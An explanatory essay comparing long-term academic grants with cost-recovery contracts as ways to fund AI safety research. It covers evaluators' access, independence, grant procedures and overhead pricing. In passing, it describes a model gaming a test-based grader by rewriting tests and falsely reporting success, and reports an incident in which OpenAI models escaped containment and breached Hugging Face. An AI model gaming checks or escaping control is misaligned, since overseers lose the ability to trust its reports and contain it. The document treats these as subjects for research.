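# Long-term academic grants and short-term cost-recovery contracts with frontier AI developers as ways to fund AI safety research

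## Two ways of paying for AI safety research, and what lies between them

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Two kinds of funding support most of this research outside the companies that build the most capable systems. Long-term grants go mostly to universities and nonprofits, run for years, and let researchers change direction as they learn more. Short contracts with an AI company cover a defined project, may pay what the project costs, and give researchers access to the company's models and internal records.

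The systems in question are mostly large language models, which TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* describes as AI systems that learn by predicting the next word across a vast amount of text. Many now also work as *agents*, carrying out tasks on a computer by themselves. A *frontier developer*, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. During training, developers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*.

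An *evaluation* is a test of a model or of the precautions around it. Researchers typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some evaluations measure what a model can do in areas such as hacking or biology. Others test for bad behaviour such as lying, or cover the developer's safety procedures. Developers run evaluations themselves and also bring in outside organisations, called *third-party evaluators*.

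AI safety research took shape in the mid-2010s around *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and later widened to include governance and the safety of whole systems. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and the neighbouring field of AI ethics for *Studying People to Study AI*, and found that 71% worked in academia. The team recruited mainly through one conference, so the share in the field as a whole may differ. The researchers said that mainly a lack of time, funding and access to participants kept them from doing studies with human subjects.

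### A fundamental question and an applied one

Some AI safety researchers try to prove that a training method produces honest answers. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that a judge, human or machine, rates highly. If the judge cannot tell a true answer from a convincing false one, both earn the same reward. A proof would have to show that, under stated conditions, a model earns the most reward by answering honestly, even on questions too hard for the judge to settle alone. Part of computational complexity theory deals with the similar problem of what a weak checker can verify about the claims of a much stronger machine. Even with a proof that honesty is the best strategy, real training might not find that strategy. This work requires mathematics and a lot of time, and a company's internal records would help very little.

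An applied question might be whether a particular training run rewarded deception. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose the task is to repair a program and the grader checks only whether it passes its tests. A model that rewrites the tests and then reports a successful repair gets full marks, so the run has rewarded deception. To find out whether this happened, a researcher has to read the attempts alongside their scores, then compare earlier and later checkpoints to see whether the habit grew. The attempts, scores and checkpoints are all on the developer's servers. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, took on a question of this kind at OpenAI in November 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the first claim on Apollo's list: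 "Training did not incentivize subversion."

### What each side gives and gets

A *long-term grant* is money that a funder commits for two years or more to research whose direction and publication the researcher controls. The funder may be a government body, a foundation, a rich individual or even a company, and can also provide computing power. In return, it gets progress reports and any public benefit from the results. The funder has real influence at the start, when it chooses among proposals. After that, the researcher decides how to pursue the question and publishes the results whether or not they are welcome.

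A *cost-recovery contract* is an agreement to do specified work at a price that covers its costs and adds little or no profit. The price depends heavily on whether "costs" means salaries alone or also a share of buildings, administration and security. The developer pays the researcher and usually provides some access that outsiders lack. In return, it gets a defined piece of work by a certain date, such as a set of test results or a review of its safeguards. The two sides negotiate the research question, so the developer can decline one it would rather leave alone. The contract also determines what the researcher can publish. It may require the developer's approval for every report, or it may let the researcher publish freely apart from *redactions*, passages the developer has the right to remove.

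### Four variables

Debates about grants and contracts usually combine four questions: who pays, how long the arrangement lasts, what access the researcher has, and who controls scope and publication. In a textbook grant, a donor funds the work for years, and the researcher controls its scope and publication, using public products and *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In a textbook contract, the developer funds the work for weeks or months, gives the researchers access to its systems, and has a say in what they examine and report. Real arrangements combine these features in various ways.

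Anthropic provides the clearest example of a developer giving more access to an evaluator it was not paying than to one it was, as of mid-October 2026. In September, the company said that it would directly fund evaluation work by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) put the expected investment at $1 billion or more from each company over five years. Because Accenture is a commercial firm, this paid work is not necessarily done under a cost-recovery contract. Anthropic was also talking to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that Beth Barnes founded after she left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought that a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. METR is funded mainly by donations and states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies. By mid-October, six METR employees had company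 hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic described its other evaluator partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Although developers don't pay METR, they give it what it calls significant free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its free use of products and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. This ties METR to the developers, though less strongly than a fee would.

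A company can also fund research without controlling it. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for independent alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, created the fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the gift does not influence how the fund selects projects and only lets it support more proposals that have already been vetted.

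An evaluator's funding and its access to a model can end at different times. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release, but got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. A donor could fund an evaluator like SecureBio for a decade without extending its access to the model. Working without a fee does not guarantee more time either. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating an incident in the summer of 2026, and the investigators had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

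*Core funding* pays for an organisation rather than a project. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months (CNBC, 2026), compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Six arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who pays | For how long | Access | Who controls scope and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University grant | A government body or foundation | Two years or more | Public products and open-weight models, unless a developer offers more | The researcher, within the proposal that won the grant |
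| Company-funded grant pool (the Alignment Project) | Public, philanthropic and industry backers, including OpenAI | Project by project, typically £50,000 to £1 million each | Optional computing power and expert support | Researchers propose and the fund selects; OpenAI has no say in selection |
| Free model credits (METR's tokens) | Developers, in kind | As long as the developers keep supplying them | Use of the models | METR chooses its own research methods |
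| Paid evaluation (Accenture at Anthropic) | Anthropic | Investment plan of five years | Employee-like in the September plan; more limited in October 2026 | Anthropic granted only limited publication rights as of October 2026 |
| Unpaid embedded project (METR at Anthropic) | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies hardware and office space | Ongoing, under Anthropic's pledge | Employee-like, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
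| Core funding for a nonprofit (METR) | Foundations, individuals and pooled funds | Not tied to any one project | None in itself | METR |

METR takes up three of the six rows. Its core funding allows it to turn down a fee, and the free credits and office space make that easier.

### The case for each

A long-term grant can pay for a mathematician to study whether honest training is provable, even if they may spend two years finding that a promising approach fails. A developer's product team would probably not sign a contract on those terms. OpenAI itself makes much of this case, arguing that large laboratories have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research, and that the field needs work that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped scaling. Several years of funding from elsewhere also lets researchers publish results unfavourable to a developer and still pay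 their staff. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC whether an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report will lose business. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, see the same danger for small evaluators that come to rely on regular contracts with a single company. METR says independent funding allows it to pursue the research directions it finds most promising.

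The best argument for contracts is that some of the most important facts are inside the companies and will stay there. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An outsider can only test the finished model and guess at how it came to behave as it does, while someone working inside can observe its training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff who made them. The work is also more likely to matter soon, because it starts from a model that the developer is training or about to release, and the findings go to people who can still fix the problem and test again before they decide on the release. A price that covers costs lets a small group do this work without finding a donor to subsidise it, and the company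 whose product made the testing necessary pays for it.

Most of the case for contracts, however, rests on access, which developers can provide without paying for the research. The argument about cost does depend on developers paying, and it has some force because few evaluators can raise $71 million from donors. Similarly, the case for grants rests largely on durability and independence from the developer, but a fund that includes a developer's money can offer both if someone else chooses what to fund and the researchers keep the right to publish.

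### Why the choice became pressing in autumn 2026

Until the summer of 2026, all this concerned a small field. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, put the number of evaluation organisations worldwide at a few dozen, and METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff. In July, OpenAI's models escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, cited that incident and the accelerating pace of AI progress. The essay committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised the same. At the end of September, the leaders of most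 of the largest US technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

None of this settled who would pay. In its Accenture announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". It said that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run, and that until then it would use different funding arrangements with different evaluators (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*). OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, on terms that critics judged well short of Altman's promise. At the end of that month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation.

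More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, set out minimum conditions for evaluators' independence on 18 September, the day of the Accenture announcement. As summarised in AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators, the evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies, which seems to conflict with the second condition. The signatories did not ask evaluators to refuse all money from developers, and a flat fee owed regardless of the findings would meet their conditions.

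## How a long-term grant works, from call for proposals to result

Grants limit funders' influence over the findings mainly through procedure. A funder publishes a call describing what it wants to pay for, researchers propose projects, reviewers score the proposals, and the funder makes awards. The winners then hire staff, do the research and publish it. After the award, the funder still decides when to pay and whether to fund the same people again.

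This section follows the Alignment Project because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the programme's rules, timetable and outcome. Few of its projects are long-term grants in the strict sense of two years or more. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), projects should generally last six to 24 months, and those that AISI pays for directly only four to six months.

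Long-term grants can differ greatly in design, as two American examples show. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research, offered researchers three or four years of funding through its 2023 call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. In July 2026, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to a single new nonprofit. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* sets out the terms.

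| | Alignment Project | NSF's safety programme | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Call on 30 July 2025 | Call on 27 February 2023 | A conversation with the funder |
| Application | Short form by 10 September; full proposal by 15 October if shortlisted | Full proposal by 26 May 2023 or 16 January 2024 | Talks with the funder |
| Decision | Planned for 5–19 November 2025 | Target of six months | Six weeks after the first conversation |
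| Who decides | A selection board, after a panel's review | NSF, usually after three to ten outside reviews | Coefficient Giving |
| Size of award | Usually £50,000 to £1 million | Up to $1.5 million | $108 million, plus $52 million on conditions |
| Length | Up to 24 months recommended | Up to three or four years | No end date announced |

The Alignment Project's first round totaled just over £27 million, or about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift. Resolution alone received more than four times that amount.

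### The call

Whoever writes the call decides which questions can win money. AISI asked for work on how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it tries to, and on how to design systems that don't try to. Academics and nonprofit researchers advise the fund on its focus. NSF wanted rigorous evidence that a whole system was safe, and it excluded research on securing systems against attackers.

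AI companies can influence a call for proposals before researchers read it. NSF and DARPA, the US defence research agency, have a newer programme called AI Forge, which covers *interpretability* (working out what happens inside a model), the control of AI systems, and robustness to attack. Its research challenges draw on several sources, including a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies (DARPA, 2026). The companies know a lot about which problems are urgent and have no say over any particular result, so I would not call this capture. But a university team that wants to study something the companies would rather ignore may find no challenge to apply under.

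### The cost of applying

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited first-stage applications to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the deliverables and timeline, and 200 on the budget. More than 800 applications came in from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 for full proposals and funded 60 projects in eight countries. That was at most 7.5% of all applications, but 59% of those shortlisted.

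UK AISI's earlier grants on the risks AI poses to infrastructure and social systems had similar odds. AISI received over 300 applications, and more than 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82. AISI then selected 20, less than 7% of the original applications.

The short first-stage form saves a lot of work when so many applicants are rejected. If it takes two working days to fill in, the 700 or so teams that AISI turned down at that stage spent about 1,400 days on it, or more than six years of one person's working time. Full proposals, at three weeks each, would have taken them nearly 50 years. The two days and three weeks are guesses, but the ratio between them seems about right. AISI gave these teams no individual feedback, so they got little for the effort beyond a draft they could revise and send elsewhere.

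NSF had no short first stage, so every applicant submitted a project description of up to 15 pages, a data management plan and a list of everyone involved. The project description needed separate sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and its validation, and NSF returned proposals that lacked any of these sections without reviewing them. NSF sends all applicants, successful or not, the full text of their reviews with the reviewers' names removed.

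Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, describes the agency as lean and professional but criticises it for burdening applicants with bureaucracy, contributing to excessive competition and preferring overly conservative research. Faherty also points out that there is no widely accepted, rigorous way to measure the quality of scientific output. That makes it hard to know whether reviewers pick better projects from 15-page proposals than from 1,200-word ones.

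### Review and selection

AISI's timetable allowed only one week after the deadline to shortlist from 800 applications. In-house experts called research sponsors judged the short application forms on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. A proposal had to meet all five criteria.

Each shortlisted team then worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks on its methods, plan and budget. The sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the final versions, because AISI did not want them arguing for proposals they had helped to write. The panel made recommendations, and a selection board made the decisions.

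Criteria like these could easily count against the mathematician who wants to find out whether honest training is provable, because it is hard to promise a proof within a timeline and a budget, and harder to say who will use it. AISI said it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term results, and some of the awards are consistent with this. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with colleagues, are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

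In a small field, the people who know enough to advise a fund often want money from it too. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the project's awards. AISI's procedure is to consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards.

Company donors raise a similar problem. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company, had backed the fund from its launch, and Microsoft joined along with OpenAI. OpenAI says its gift has no influence on selection, and the timing supports this, since experts had already reviewed the proposals. But AISI's guidance lets each funder in the coalition review and score applications by its own criteria, which leaves more room for influence than OpenAI's statement suggests. A company that used this right would help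 choose the research, even if it never saw a draft of the results.

NSF set stricter limits on donors. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $5 million towards the safety programme, a quarter of the planned $20 million. The donors could watch the review and read unattributed comments, but NSF ran the process and made the decisions. Donors' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. A fund with company backers could copy these rules at almost no cost, and I think it should.

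Resolution's grant went through much faster. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the nonprofit's founding to June and the announcement to early July, so there was hardly an organisation to assess. Coefficient Giving was backing Geoffrey Irving, who leads it, and a plan to use AI systems to speed up the mathematical theory of alignment. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grant as Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety and explains that the funder wants to fund teams generously when it believes in them.

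Waiting six weeks instead of six months is an advantage when models improve this quickly, but the result depends on one funder's judgement of a few people. An error in that judgement does far more damage than a bad pick among 60 projects would. This approach also doesn't help good researchers whom the funder has never met, who could at least make their case in 1,200 words in an open call.

### From the award to the first hire

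Projects start some time after the grant is won. AISI planned to tell applicants the outcome by 19 November 2025 and wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement. It announced the first awards publicly on 20 February 2026, almost seven months after the call, though winners may have heard privately before then.

Applicants worried about the start date. One asked how a university could recruit a researcher in two weeks, when each week of delay would shorten a project of a few months. UK AISI replied that teams could include recruitment time in their plans and that it would not reject a strong proposal solely because the team needed time to recruit. That helps with the start date, but the job still lasts only as long as the project. For example, the fund can pay a PhD student for work within the project but does not aim to cover a four-year PhD.

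Small organisations have a further difficulty, because the fund pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. The average award is about £450,000. Spread over a year, that is £37,500 a month, which the host institution has to spend before it gets anything back. A university can manage this without much trouble, but a three-person nonprofit may not have the cash. AISI can make one advance payment in exceptional cases. It covers all eligible costs, including some overheads.

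AISI's standard agreement is not negotiable, though other funders in the coalition may set different terms. The agreement is with the institution rather than the researcher. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends and the funding does not transfer.

Resolution's grant has a $108 million base, which includes a small budget for grants to other groups. The remaining $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Resolution offers salaries well above what universities and nonprofits usually pay, but it cannot match the shares that frontier developers give their staff. If the best candidates prefer the shares, Resolution may hire fewer of them and receive less of the $52 million. This arrangement is sensible for Coefficient Giving because it avoids paying for researchers who are never hired.

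### Research, reporting and publication

During the grant, researchers run the experiments or write the proofs, and they decide what the results mean. How freely they can change course depends on the reporting rules, and the Alignment Project's rules are somewhat like those of a contract. It typically expects monthly calls with the research sponsor, ties payments to milestones, and requires a final report, which AISI checks against the agreed outcomes. If a team cannot finish, a formal review follows, and the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back unless the team has good reasons.

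Suppose a team finds in its third month that its approach can't work. This may be the most scientifically useful thing it learns all year, but its next payment depends on a milestone that no longer makes sense. A sympathetic sponsor will probably agree to a new plan, but the team has to ask, and a cautious team might carry on with the old plan instead.

NSF requires reports less often. Grant holders must submit one each year, then a final report and a short account for the public within 120 days of the grant ending. NSF posts the public account exactly as the researcher submits it. Donors to the safety programme receive information from the annual and final reports, but only after NSF has chosen the projects.

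The Alignment Project differs most from a standard grant in its rules on publication. Researchers own the intellectual property they create, and the fund gets a free worldwide licence to use it. But when applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, AISI answered that any restrictions would depend on the funding source and the type of project, and advised them to clarify the requirements before releasing results. This is partly because the coalition includes venture capital investors, who may take a stake in for-profit applicants and want to protect commercial information. A university team on a government grant probably faces little practical risk of restrictions, but researchers can't assume that a grant leaves them free to publish without checking the agreement.

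If the projects began around the February announcement and keep to the recommended lengths, those lasting six months or more should finish between late summer 2026 and early 2028.

### When the money runs out or the funder changes its mind

A grant holder who wants to continue needs another grant, which the funder may not offer. In February 2026, UK AISI said that applications for the next round of The Alignment Project would open that summer. By August, the notice on *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run further academic grant programmes. A researcher who had missed the 2025 deadline and spent the spring preparing for the second round could not apply, and neither could a winner with a six-month project who had hoped for another grant.

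A four-year award lasts its full term only if the funder continues to honour it. The first awards in NSF's safety programme, worth $10.9 million, went to 11 projects (Cooper, 2024), but the agency has since archived the programme and nobody can apply to it now. NSF as a whole lost 18.3% of its workforce between September 2024 and October 2025, according to Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026). It also terminated thousands of existing grants, and in February 2026 it planned to cut its calls for proposals from more than 200 to 100 or fewer.

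NSF was also on course to make only about 6,100 new awards in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, 46% below the average for 2021 to 2024 and the fewest since the early 1980s. These figures come from 文 (2026), *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a summary of reporting by *Nature*. Awards fell mainly because $1 billion of the agency's $8.8 billion budget had gone into a central account that the core programmes could not use. An NSF employee said that most of this money was for an initiative on "grand research challenges" in fields such as advanced materials and AI, so some may yet reach AI researchers. Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF was still more than a billion dollars behind on its grants with nine days of the fiscal year left.

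A change in how NSF pays has also reduced the number of new awards. The agency used to pay for many grants in yearly instalments, so a three-year grant of $900,000 took $300,000 from each year's budget. Now NSF mostly commits the full amount at the start, so the same grant takes $900,000 from the first year's budget, while the agency is still paying the remaining instalments on older grants. The pressure on new awards should ease once those older grants are paid off. Researchers who win awards may be better off, because their second and third years no longer depend on future budgets.

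Selection may become more political. In May, the White House budget office proposed that political appointees vet research grants to make sure they advance the president's priorities, starting on 1 October, according to Galileo's *Trump taglia i finanziamenti alla ricerca di base* (2026). Concern about independence in AI safety usually focuses on companies, but under such a rule a government funder could also reject a well-reviewed project because it disliked the subject.

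NSF remains involved in AI safety through AI Forge, but on a much shorter timescale. AI Forge projects last 12 months, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, and budgets in the first cycle were capped at $1.5 million. The largest awards in the old safety programme had the same ceiling but could run for four years. Each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, so colleagues compete with each other before the government sees anything. The organisers expect a new call about every six months, which gives losing teams another chance. A year is enough to test a defence against attacks on a model, but too short for a PhD or for a proof that might take three years to find.

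NSF still offers longer awards. According to MeriTalk's *NSF Opens $1.5B Foundational-Research Portfolio*, on 17 August 2026 it opened 12 calls worth more than $1.5 billion across the sciences, including computing, and encouraged researchers to request up to five years of funding if their research question justifies it. None of the 12 is specifically for AI safety, so alignment researchers will compete with other computer scientists, and the funding depends on annual appropriations from Congress.

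## How a contract is priced and what cost recovery covers

An evaluator that signs a six-month contract with a frontier developer has to set its own price, whereas a university that wins an NSF award receives its direct costs plus overheads at a rate it has already agreed with the government. If the evaluator charges too little, it has to cover the shortfall from donations or savings, or lay off staff.

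In a hypothetical contract, a nonprofit evaluator with four researchers agrees to find out whether one of a developer's training runs rewarded a model for falsely reporting success. The job should take six months. Direct costs are $300,000, and overheads bring the total to $450,000.

### What the contract contains

The *statement of work* defines the job. Here it names the training run, the checkpoints and records that the evaluator can examine, and the developer's staff who will answer questions. It should also set dates for the developer to provide this access, because the evaluator still has to pay four salaries if the records arrive a month late.

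*Deliverables* are what the evaluator must hand over, such as a briefing after three months and a final report with the test code. The developer normally has to accept each one before it pays. The evaluator is safest if the contract requires the developer to accept any report that answers the agreed questions. If the developer only has to pay for a report it finds satisfactory, it can withhold the last instalment because it dislikes the result.

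The developer may pay a fixed price or reimburse actual costs up to a ceiling. With a fixed price, the evaluator pays for any overrun. If the hypothetical job takes seven months instead of six at the same monthly cost, it costs $525,000, and the evaluator loses $75,000. Reimbursement moves that risk to the developer, up to the ceiling, but the evaluator has to keep timesheets and receipts for the developer to check.

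The *payment schedule* determines how much cash the evaluator needs before it can start. Suppose the developer owes $150,000 on signing, $150,000 after the briefing and $150,000 after the final report, and pays each invoice a month late. The evaluator spends $75,000 a month. Towards the end of the fourth month, it has spent $300,000 and received $150,000, leaving it $150,000 short. It is short by the same amount when it delivers the final report. It therefore needs $150,000 in the bank at the start, even though the contract eventually covers all its costs. Some grants have required recipients to cover more of their costs before being paid. UK AISI used to pay the winners of one of its grant schemes only when they finished, but switched to monthly payments after hearing that this strained small organisations.

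A *confidentiality* clause covers what the researchers must keep secret, for how long, and what they may publish. Keeping secrets adds the costs of separate laptops, secure offices and lawyers' time. The evaluator can also lose future work, since a rival developer may not want to hire people who have just spent six months reading its competitor's training records.

The evaluator usually keeps ownership of the tests it brought to the project, and the two sides negotiate who owns whatever it creates during the project. If the developer gets the new tests, the evaluator can't run them on another company's models and has to build replacements. The developer could also train its models on the new tests, after which a good score on them would mean very little.

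Either side can usually end the contract early under a *termination* clause, often with 30 days' notice. A fair clause makes the developer pay for finished work and for commitments that the evaluator can't cancel, but it probably won't cover researchers' salaries between contracts. Grants can end early too. The White House budget office's proposed grant rule would give agencies more power to terminate awards midway, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026).

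### From direct costs to a price

*Direct costs* are those that the project itself causes. In the example, they are $240,000 for salaries, $45,000 for computing and $15,000 for travel and other expenses. The *indirect rate* comes from the accounts of the whole organisation. If the evaluator spends $2 million a year directly on projects and $1 million on rent, administration, security and legal work, its rate is 50%. The full cost of a project is then:

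full cost = direct costs + indirect rate × eligible direct costs

The 50% rate applies only to eligible direct costs, because funders often exclude some items, such as large pieces of equipment. If everything in the example is eligible, the full cost is $300,000 + 50% × $300,000 = $450,000. If $60,000 of the direct costs were for excluded equipment, the full cost would be $300,000 + 50% × $240,000 = $420,000.

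The rate also depends on how much the organisation spends on projects. If project spending falls to $1.6 million while rent and lawyers still cost $1 million, the rate rises to 62.5%, and a contract priced at 50% no longer covers its share of those costs.

To see how much of the cost a payment covers, divide one by the other:

recovery rate = income ÷ full cost

A grant that caps overheads at 15% of direct costs pays $345,000 for the invented project. The recovery rate is 77%, and the evaluator has to find the other $105,000. A contract at full cost pays $450,000 and recovers 100%, but only if another contract starts straight away. If two unpaid months follow, the evaluator has eight months of costs and six months of income. The price it needs is:

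break-even price = full cost ÷ share of time that is paid

If a team has contract work for six of eight months, a six-month project that costs $450,000 breaks even at $450,000 ÷ 75% = $600,000, which also covers the two idle months. This estimate is slightly too high in practice because some spending stops when the project does. Without computing and travel, the idle months cost $130,000 rather than $150,000, so the break-even price is $580,000.

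| How a client or funder pays for the invented project | Income | Cost to cover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant with overheads capped at 15% | $345,000 | $450,000 | 77% |
| Contract at full cost, next contract starts at once | $450,000 | $450,000 | 100% |
| Contract at full cost, then two unpaid months | $450,000 | $600,000 | 75% |
| Contract at the break-even price, then two unpaid months | $600,000 | $600,000 | 100% |

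A full-cost contract with a two-month gap is slightly worse for the evaluator than a continuous grant with a 15% cap. The contract leaves it $18,750 short for each month of costs, and the grant $17,500. The contract is better only if the gap is shorter than about eight weeks. Evaluators can easily spend that long negotiating the next statement of work, and they have to negotiate every six months, while a team with a three-year grant does so once.

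A developer may reasonably ask why it should pay $600,000 for six months of work that costs $450,000. The extra $150,000 pays a trained team between contracts so that it is available at short notice. Consulting firms build this idle time into their daily rates. A nonprofit that describes its price as "cost recovery" may find the charge harder to justify, although salaries between contracts are a real cost, like rent.

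### What British universities recover

British universities have to calculate the full cost of their research and compare it with what sponsors pay, using a method called the Transparent Approach to Costing (TRAC). The Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026) gives the results for 128 institutions in England and Northern Ireland.

| Who pays for the research | Income (£ million) | Full cost (£ million) | Recovery rate |
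|---|---|---|---|
| Government departments other than the research councils | 1,531 | 1,955 | 78.3% |
| Industry and other sponsors | 1,362 | 1,780 | 76.5% |
| Research councils | 2,544 | 3,644 | 69.8% |
| UK charities | 1,175 | 2,107 | 55.8% |
| European Union | 299 | 536 | 55.7% |
| Training of PhD and other research students | 1,392 | 3,151 | 44.2% |
| The university itself | 541 | 3,260 | 16.6% |
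| All research, including £2,102 million in general research funding | 10,944 | 16,433 | 66.6% |

None of the outside sponsors pays the full cost of research. Companies pay a much larger share than British charities do, which fits the usual view that contracts cover more of the cost than grants. But they pay a slightly smaller share than government departments.

The industry row is a poor guide to company contracts, though, because it also includes overseas charities. A grant from an American foundation to a British university goes into the same row as a contract with an AI company. American foundations pay for a lot of AI safety research, so the row combines the two arrangements most worth comparing.

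The British definition of full cost includes a margin for long-term investment on top of what the university spends. Across all activities, this margin is 7.3% of full cost. If research for industry carries about the same margin, sponsors in that row pay a little over 80% of what universities spend on it, so universities still lose money. The figures cover every subject, including medicine and engineering, which need expensive laboratories. An AI research group that doesn't need one might recover a larger share of its costs.

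Some of the shortfall is deliberate, because UK research councils generally aim to pay 80% of full cost. UKRI's *Research Financial Sustainability Data Pack* (2023) suggests several reasons why universities recover even less, including inflation, promises to match the funder's money, and the way researchers price their proposals. A professor who badly wants a company's data, or a result to publish, may well agree to a low price and leave the university to cover the loss.

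Universities can run research at a loss because they have other income. In 2024–25, teaching without state funding, mainly of overseas students, brought in 147% of its cost, a surplus of £3.57 billion. That surplus did not cover the £5.49 billion deficit on research, and the number of overseas students on taught postgraduate courses fell by 14.7% that year. A small evaluator has no tuition income, so if it recovers 77% of its costs on every project, it needs a donor for the rest.

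### The American dispute over a 15% cap

In the United States, each research institution negotiates with the federal government the rate at which its federal grants pay for overheads, or indirect costs. Rates often range from 50% to 70% of direct costs (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Trump administration abandons Supreme Court challenge to NIH indirect cost cap*). On 7 February 2025, the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research funder, announced that it would pay all institutions a rate of 15%. For a university with a 60% rate, the overhead payment on $1 million of direct costs would have dropped from $600,000 to $150,000.

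NIH (2025) pointed out that $9 billion of the $35 billion it spent on grants in a year went to overheads, and that private foundations pay much lower rates. Higher Ed Dive's *NIH cap on indirect research costs struck down on appeal* reports that the agency expected its cap to save $4 billion, which it planned to spend on direct costs so that more of the money would go to research itself.

The universities answered that somebody has to pay for laboratories, computing systems and administrators, whatever the government calls them. A university that lost this money could do less research or pay for buildings and administration from other funds. The comparison with foundations also has a weakness, because a foundation can pay 10% towards a building that the university already maintains with federal money and tuition fees. If the government also paid 10%, the university would have to find another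 source for most of the upkeep.

In January 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the lower court's decision against the cap, because the cap broke both NIH's own rules and a law that Congress had passed to prevent such a change. The courts therefore did not have to decide what a fair rate would be. The administration did not appeal to the Supreme Court by the April deadline. Judges also blocked 15% caps at the Department of Energy, the Pentagon and NSF. *US must pay university group's legal fees* (Thomas and Scarcella, 2026) reports that in August a judge ordered the government to pay the legal fees of the university association that had won the Pentagon case.

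Congress has also protected negotiated indirect-cost rates. APLU's *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), a compilation by an association of public universities, quotes the laws for the 2026 fiscal year, which require NSF to keep applying these rates as it did in 2024 and forbid it to spend money on changing them. Similar clauses cover NIH, the Department of Energy and the Pentagon. But Congress also wants the costs to be easier to see, and it has told the White House budget office to discuss alternatives to the present system, including one that the universities proposed. A separate defence law would let the Pentagon change its rates once it has worked out a model with the research community that lowers them for every institution.

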